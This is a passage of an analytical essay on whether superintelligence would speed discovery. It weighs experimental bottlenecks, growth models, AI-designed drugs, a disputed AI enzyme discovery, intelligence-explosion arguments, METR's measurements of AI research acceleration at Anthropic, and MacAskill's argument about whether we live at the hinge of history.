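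Critics have also called the forecast too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader points out that it is hard to be confident that nobody could speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. That is true, but it is equally hard to be confident that somebody could.

Amodei has kept the same general view. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about risks, repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word. In September 2026, soon after calling for AI development to slow down, he told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases.

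### Better thinking and fewer experiments

Thought can make an experiment easier. Physicists do not know whether gravity obeys quantum theory, and they once assumed that a test would require particles at the Planck energy, roughly a million billion times the energy of collisions in the largest collider. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, describes how two groups of theorists independently found another way. If gravity is a quantum force, it should be able to entangle two objects, linking their states in a way that no classical force could, and experimenters could look for this at low energies. This test isn't possible with present technology, but it is much closer to being possible than any test at the Planck energy.

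The idea did not remove the need for an experiment. Kent says that physicists still disagree about exactly what the test would show, and that the early hope of a clean answer seems too optimistic. Still, he expects it to confirm or rule out the most interesting alternatives to quantum gravity proposed so far. A better theorist could presumably find more such shortcuts, and find them sooner.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, argue that a "cognitive bottleneck" increasingly limits science. In their view, scientists struggle to process all their information, think of hypotheses and check them. Even where experiments set the pace, they say, AI could compare a hypothesis with more past results than any person could, and so improve the design of the next experiment. Several of them are cosmologists, who already have enormous surveys to analyse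 and can test many ideas in simulations, so thinking is more likely to be the bottleneck in their field than in one that has to wait for the results of experiments on mice.

Protein design provides some direct evidence. Biologists want small proteins, called binders, that attach tightly to a chosen target and might block it or deliver a drug to it. In 2022, leading designers still made tens of thousands of candidates for each target in the hope that a few would work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20 per cent of Claude's designs succeeded across 15 targets. If each design has a one in five chance, a laboratory needs to test about five, on average, to find one that works. However, the success rate ranged from 90 per cent for the easiest target to zero for the hardest. Biologists had also studied most of the targets extensively, and Anthropic was testing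 its own product. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) calls this work an early step towards drug discovery.

### Falling research productivity

Economists have found that the same amount of research effort now yields less progress than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided a field's rate of progress by the number of researchers working in it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers.

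Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to one eighteenth of its former level. The paper also reports declines in farming and medicine. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, a rate at which it halves every 13 years.

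These figures do not show whether thinking or experiment has become harder. The measure of effort includes spending on equipment as well as salaries, so research productivity falls if ideas become harder to think of or if experiments become more expensive. Both have probably happened. Ernest Rutherford's team discovered the atomic nucleus with apparatus that fitted on a bench, whereas physicists needed a collider 27 kilometres round to find the Higgs boson. A superintelligence would help a great deal with ideas that have become hard to think of, but it would still need the collider unless it found a way to do without one.

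### Weak links

Jones has spent much of the time since then studying how such bottlenecks would affect growth in a world with AI. In 2019, he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones published a model in which producing anything, including a new idea, requires many different tasks. Machines gradually take over the tasks, but a lot of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that people still do limit total output, however cheap the rest become. Growth in the model could still explode if machines took over every task in making both goods and ideas.

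Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, call the scarce tasks weak links. Their models use a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero it does not help at all. At 1 or above, unlimited amounts of one task could produce unlimited output. With thinking T and experiment E in the proportions used above, a formula of the same type is:

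Output = (0.4 × T^r + 0.6 × E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

T and E both start at 1, so output does too. If thinking becomes unlimited and the amount of experiment stays the same, the result depends very heavily on σ:

| σ | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.67 times |
| 0.75 | 4.6 times |
| 0.9 | 99 times |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. Kelly in effect thinks σ is low for science, while Amodei expects it to rise as machines find ways round the slow steps. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of σ for thinking and experiment. Jones and Tonetti cite a value of 0.4 to 0.5 for machinery and labour in the economy, but those are different inputs.

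Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data and use it to project future growth. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks firms had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

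In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to disagreement about weak links. But some of the gap comes from disagreement about when automation will arrive. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. He expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

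How much a superintelligence would speed up discovery depends on which steps hold discovery back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert a matrix (a routine calculation on a grid of numbers) extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A superintelligence would by definition make those decisions better than people do, so the decisions would no longer hold discovery back. But it would still have to wait for slow experiments, scarce materials and, often, permission.

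### More code, but few more programs

Software gives a recent example of weak links. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, activity changed by these amounts:

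| Measure of activity | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows it, such as code review. They also found that the number of new apps in four large app stores had risen overall, but total use of new apps had not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations.

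The study was not randomised, so developers who took up AI may have been about to get busier anyway. The tools released during the study also improved quickly. And the bottleneck was mostly human attention, which matters less if a machine can reliably review its own code. The study is therefore better evidence about AI systems working with people than about a superintelligence working alone. But even perfect software needs users, and people have limited time each day to try new apps.

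### The enzyme dispute

Experiments also set the pace in a biological discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported the first results from the company's new laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. An expert would have needed weeks or months to do the same.

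In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that scientists had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic credited Claude with recognising the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

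Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is listed as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent application that includes them. His group found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published them. While using Claude for writing and coding, he had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the systems. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

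Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The New York Times reviewed messages and other documents that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research, but they do not show that his work reached the agents. Mestre conceded that it might be a coincidence, since everyone in the field does much the same things. He said that nobody could be sure without looking more closely at what the agents had done, and Anthropic had not described its exact prompts.

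If Anthropic is right, its agents quickly found something that had taken specialists years. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the 21 hours are much weaker evidence of how fast a machine can discover things by itself. Either way, the agents' finding added little, because a group in Copenhagen already knew it and was writing it up. Both the agents and Mestre's group also relied on data that other people had collected, including RNA measurements from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria.

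The search took less than a day, but when Anthropic made its announcement, nobody knew what the system did. Early experiments suggested that it might be programmable, like CRISPR. Human scientists were running all the experiments, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug trials are a harder test than finding a gene, because a drug has to work in people. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch. Insilico Medicine had gone further than most with rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. It used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to attack it, and had a candidate drug in about 18 months. The first human trials took about three more years. In results published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after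 twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. This is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists designed with physics simulations and machine learning, succeeded in larger final-stage trials in 2025, though people disagree about whether to call it AI-designed.

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results up to the end of 2023. In the first phase, which mainly tests whether a drug is safe, AI-discovered drugs succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, which is roughly normal. Only ten drugs had finished the second phase, but the results are what one would expect if AI had become good at designing molecules and was still no better than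 people at knowing which part of a disease to attack. A better understanding of disease would save far more experiments than better molecules do, because companies spend most of their money and time on drugs that fail.

### Does mathematics predict other fields?

Wang, of Meta, thinks a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back in most subjects. His argument, published on 22 November 2026 according to Exame's *Claude resolveu um grande desafio matemático* (2026), starts from a school mathematics contest that an OpenAI model mastered in December 2024. Wang says the contest's hardest problems already required more raw intelligence than everyday engineering or business. In his view, AI took longer to become useful in those areas because it lacked specialised knowledge and practical skills, which researchers have largely supplied since. He writes that "lack of raw intelligence was not the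 bottleneck", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He considers the Riemann hypothesis harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field, so he expects those fields, including biology, to follow.

But Wang also says that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" are still missing, according to Business Today. Kelly could agree with nearly all of that. If biology lacks experimentation, a proof about prime numbers is weak evidence of how soon biologists will find cures.

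Understanding AI, a newsletter run by the journalist Timothy Lee, also doubts the first part of the argument. An AI that solved the Riemann hypothesis may not be as capable outside abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. It might still struggle to plan a wedding, which people find easier. Wang's argument puts all intellectual tasks on a single scale of difficulty, but Kelly and others deny that such a scale exists.

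The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a position between these two. In a post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". On this view, AI's success in mathematics is a good guide to how it will do in other subjects with clear tests, such as chip design, but a poor guide to how it will do in history or ethics.

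The speed and expense of a test matter as well as its clarity. Suppose a system needs 10,000 attempts to get good at something. If a computer can mark each attempt in a minute, that takes about a week. If each attempt is a year-long trial, it takes 10,000 years. Running all the trials at once would take only a year, but the system couldn't learn from one before starting the next. A drug trial gives a fairly definite answer, so medicine meets Yudkowsky's condition, but trials are slow and very expensive.

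### What result would settle it

One could test this by giving similar laboratories the same equipment and budget, and choosing at random whether a machine or people direct each one. The organisers would choose questions in advance that nobody had answered, even privately, to avoid a dispute like Mestre's. Other laboratories would then check the answers. If thinking takes 40 per cent of the time, a machine that needed as many experiments as people would finish at most 1.67 times as fast, as Kelly's objection suggests. If it needed only a sixth of the laboratory time, it could finish ten times as fast, and Amodei's forecast for biology would look about right.

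Such a trial would be expensive, and drug companies may provide an answer sooner. If drugs chosen by machines started passing the second phase 80 per cent of the time, across many diseases and several companies, it would be hard to deny that the machines understood something about disease that people had missed. If the rate stayed near 40 per cent while AI systems went on solving famous problems in mathematics, Wang's inference from one field to the others would look wrong. Neither result would reveal much about philosophy, where people don't have to wait for experiments.

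## Would machines that improve machines keep accelerating?

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for slow biological processes such as aging. A machine that was good at this research could help to build a better AI researcher, which could help to build a better one still. I. J. Good expected such a loop to produce an intelligence explosion.

The claim about the history of thought does not depend on continued acceleration. Suppose engineers built a machine that did twice as much good intellectual work as all people together, and neither people nor the machine ever improved it. The machine would still do most of the world's thinking, and it might discover things that human researchers never would.

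An intelligence explosion would take machines further beyond humans, and sooner. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and a machine twice as good as humanity would fall far short of that. With an explosion, the step from a machine as good as one researcher to a machine better than everyone might take months instead of decades. If progress were slow, there might be a long series of better machines, and it would be hard to say which of them was the great event.

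### Chalmers's argument

In his formal version of Good's argument, Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

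Here, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably make AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

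The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point. Chalmers gives this as one way the thesis might fail. Intelligence might also have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

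Chalmers also notes that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. So he offers a version that does not mention intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that improves along with it, such as scientific reasoning. Whether the second ability would keep up depends on which ability it is. Chalmers thinks the case is perhaps better for doing science than for being happy.

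### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". A machine uses its capacity for thought to improve its hardware or software, which gives it more capacity to make further improvements. Yudkowsky has compared this to a nuclear pile, in which neutrons from each splitting atom may split others. The reaction dies away if each split causes slightly less than one more on average, and grows if it causes slightly more than one.

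Part of his evidence came from human evolution. Natural selection does not improve as the brains it produces improve, yet hominid brains kept growing for a few million years. If each further gain in intelligence had been far harder to find than the last, he argued, selection should have stalled. Machines that designed machines would have an advantage over selection, because the designer would improve too.

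This is suggestive, but selection favors survival and reproduction. Brains may have kept growing because culture gave our ancestors more to learn, as Henrich's work would suggest, rather than because larger brains were much better at solving new problems. It also doesn't follow that a cleverer brain would have been proportionately better at designing brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements by different people across an economy, and that any one project depends on the others for nearly all its tools. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools, and asked whether anyone would expect it to take over the world. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart tried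 something like this in the 1960s. His group built tools to make itself better at building tools, and its inventions included the computer mouse. Other firms copied the ideas, and the group never got far ahead.

Hanson objects mainly to the idea of a local explosion, in which one project's machine improves far faster than the rest of the world. He still thought the whole economy might one day double every few weeks. If he is right, the arrival of a single machine would not be the most significant event in the history of thought, but the arrival of a population of machines that trade improvements might be. His argument is weaker where a project can keep its improvements secret, as AI companies now try to do.

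### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that proponents have not given nearly enough evidence for growth that accelerates for so long. Ideas get harder to find, he says, and bottlenecks and physical resources limit growth. He also doubts that better inputs bring proportionately better performance. In fields such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly steady improvements. If that pattern held, further doublings of computing power would keep improving the systems steadily, but not at an accelerating rate.

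One answer is that it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as Chalmers warned. In chess, a 400-point advantage in Elo rating means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are equally correct. But this doesn't help proponents of an intelligence explosion much, because they also have to choose a scale before they can claim there will be one. It would be better to measure something people want for its own sake, such as how quickly a field solves its problems.

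A better answer to the problem that ideas get harder to find is that improved AI systems could do more of the AI research. Chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors, but better chips did not become researchers. Progress in AI may accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad is right that somebody has to show that the supply would grow that fast.

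### The condition for acceleration

The idea production function makes this condition exact. In Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^φ, let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software twice as efficient lets those computers do twice as much research, effort L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L and absorbing the constant into δ gives:

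Ȧ = δ × A^(λ + φ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ × A^(λ + φ − 1)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than 1 − φ, that is, if extra research effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is less than 1 − φ, growth slows.

Take the simple case where 1 − φ is 1. If λ is 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The difference looks small at first, but it builds up. If the first doubling takes a year, these are the times to reach larger gains:

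| λ | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Twenty doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 20 years | 101 years |

In the top row, the formula reaches infinity after about 7.7 years. No real quantity can do that, so the formula must stop applying before then. In the bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in twenty years. A loop that slows down could therefore still produce a machine far more capable than people.

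This loop accelerates only if the ratio of λ to 1 − φ exceeds 1. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole, the ratio is only about 0.3, so most industries would fall far short. Software might be different. In work for Forethought, the research organisation that also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at past efficiency gains in fields such as image recognition and concluded that the ratio for AI software might well exceed 1. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it more likely than not that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but gave only about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

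A range from 0.4 to 3.6 is compatible with a loop that soon slows and with one that keeps accelerating. The estimates also have a bias that is hard to remove. Researchers' computing power for experiments grew while they were improving the software, so some of the progress credited to their efforts may have come from the added computing power. If computing power stopped growing, the same effort would achieve less. A ratio measured when software was inefficient may also fall as the software approaches whatever limit it has.

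### How strong the loop has been

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a rough calculation for AI companies. Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They ask whether progress could keep speeding up without more people or computing power from outside. For that, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

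- the return to research, meaning how far AI software improves when research effort rises
- how far research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how far AI becomes more capable when its software improves

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent or so more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity that the real figure had been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Productivity doubles about every five points at 15 per cent and about every eight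 at 9 per cent.

On these figures the loop was about three fifths as strong as it needed to be, but it seemed to be getting stronger. Two of the researchers who made the calculation call it a loose first draft in a note for METR (2026), and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical. He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong and wants better data. The first estimate implies that the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong, and the gap between the two estimates shows how poor the data are.

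Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of building a model more than with others. Once one necessary process takes almost no effort with AI, further progress depends on the others, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already gets 50 per cent of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double that.

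### Who produces the measurements

Outside measurements have had trouble keeping up with the systems. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI can complete half the time. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon had seemed to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year, but an update in January 2026 found much faster growth. By May, METR could say only that the horizon of one new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above that unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

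Much of the other evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic gives some of its own figures in *When AI builds itself*. In September 2026 it also published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision.

| Measure | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
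| Code merged per engineer per day | about 8 times as many lines in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing power spent on coding agents | up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times | Anthropic |
| Productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls and interviews |
| Productivity of technical workers using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | the workers themselves, in a METR survey |

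Most of these figures measure activity or opinion rather than progress. OpenAI's 100-fold rise may count against a strong loop, since a company that spends far more on research and improves only a little faster gets a lower return. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't show that people judge their productivity any better. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

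### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speedup, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

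METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report two reasons this estimate might overstate the change. Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper. The speedup may also apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program can grade, not to "messy" ones.

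Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it would risk giving other companies "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That fits Hanson's view that innovations spread, though it also shows a company trying to stop that spread. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they do give it access to their models (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

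The finding also affects how to read Anthropic's own account. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had set itself a threshold that it would reach when AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

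### From a doubled pace to an explosion

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to METR's assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through better software and more training compute. If each used to provide half the progress and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's range is two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as labour, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Labour must then be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour must be roughly ten times as productive.

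This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Other reasonable assumptions would give quite different answers, as Cotra acknowledges, and the staff's figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

Research can also double in pace without continuing to accelerate. If AI made research twice as fast in 2025 and had no further effect, progress would continue at the higher speed and the line on the graph would bend once, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep bending it upwards. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this difference using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an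 acceleration. METR's result therefore does not show whether the number is above 1 at Anthropic.

It does make a strong loop more likely than it seemed in September. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at double the pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts within a week. Several of them had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, and they calculated that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. Unless people deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50 per cent chance of that before 2029.

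Tests of AI systems doing research on their own give that forecast less support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The Decoder describes another test, based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each 1 per cent improvement taking about 16 hours of work, and AI agents had contributed little. Neither test used the internal models that METR examined, so both may be out of date. But McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

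Even an explosion in AI research might not spread to the rest of thought. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. Those abilities, perhaps along with mathematics and coding, might improve much faster than abilities that are harder to test. This is Chalmers's question about whether other abilities keep up with the self-amplifying one, and METR's doubt about messy tasks leaves it open. A narrow explosion could put machines centuries ahead of people in number theory but leave them not much better at history or ethics.

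## Is it too improbable that the greatest event lies close to us?

If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a machine smarter than humanity could arrive within the lifetimes of most people alive today. People have been thinking for hundreds of thousands of years and may go on for millions more. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the greatest event in all that time happened during our lives, and some philosophers treat this as a reason to doubt that it will.

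The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history," because the world had never changed so fast and people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors. He thought humanity would survive this period if it acted wisely for the next few centuries. In a 2015 talk he added that this period might be the most critical in the history of the universe, since there may be no other intelligent life. He gave hardly any argument for the claim. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tried to make it precise and concluded that it is probably false.

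### Influence is not significance

MacAskill ranks times by their influence, which he defines as the expected good a person could do at a given time by spending a fixed amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. This definition suits his question of whether altruists should spend now or save.

Influence, in MacAskill's sense, depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and had a chance to talk him out of politics, had great influence even if they let the chance go. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a "pivotal" time and still had little influence. MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, adds that the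 twentieth century may have been more important than the seventeenth and yet given each altruist less influence, because about five times as many people were alive.

The origin of language could be the most significant event in the history of thought even though the first speakers had almost no influence, because they could not know what they had started. The same could be true of superintelligence if it would arrive and have the same effects whatever anyone did. Conversely, the people who draft a constitution for a world government might have enormous influence without adding to anyone's understanding.

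MacAskill's argument from improbability carries over to significance all the same, because it works for almost any superlative.

### Three royal flushes in a row

MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. Under this assumption, before looking at the evidence, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. Similarly, a person in Scotland would have a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its 100 funniest people. MacAskill estimates that if humanity settles even a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, a trillion trillion people are still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is 1 in 100 million.

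A low prior can give way to evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but someone who deals the cards and looks at them should believe their eyes. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is more like dealing the whole pack in perfect order, which ought to make people suspect that nobody shuffled it. In this case the suspicion is that people are bad at judging the importance of their own time. What is happening now is vivid, and people who want action on some danger have a motive to rate it highly. In the third century BC Li Si, a minister of the state of Qin, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (The dynasty fell about fifteen years after the conquest, though imperial rule lasted for two thousand.)

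A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. According to MacAskill, a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as "decisive". Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill did not see how the arguments of Bostrom and others could be that strong, since they were informal and mostly lacked data or trends.

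That description is a little out of date, since METR's study of Anthropic uses data and forecasters now extrapolate from trends. But this evidence concerns how soon a superintelligence might come, and it is very little help in judging whether anything later could surpass it.

### Six revolutions or three thousand centuries

The answer depends mostly on the prior, which in turn depends on what one compares our time with. If n events come in random order of greatness, the latest has a probability of 1/n of being the greatest. The odds against it are then n − 1 to 1, so evidence with a Bayes factor of n − 1 in its favor would make the odds even.

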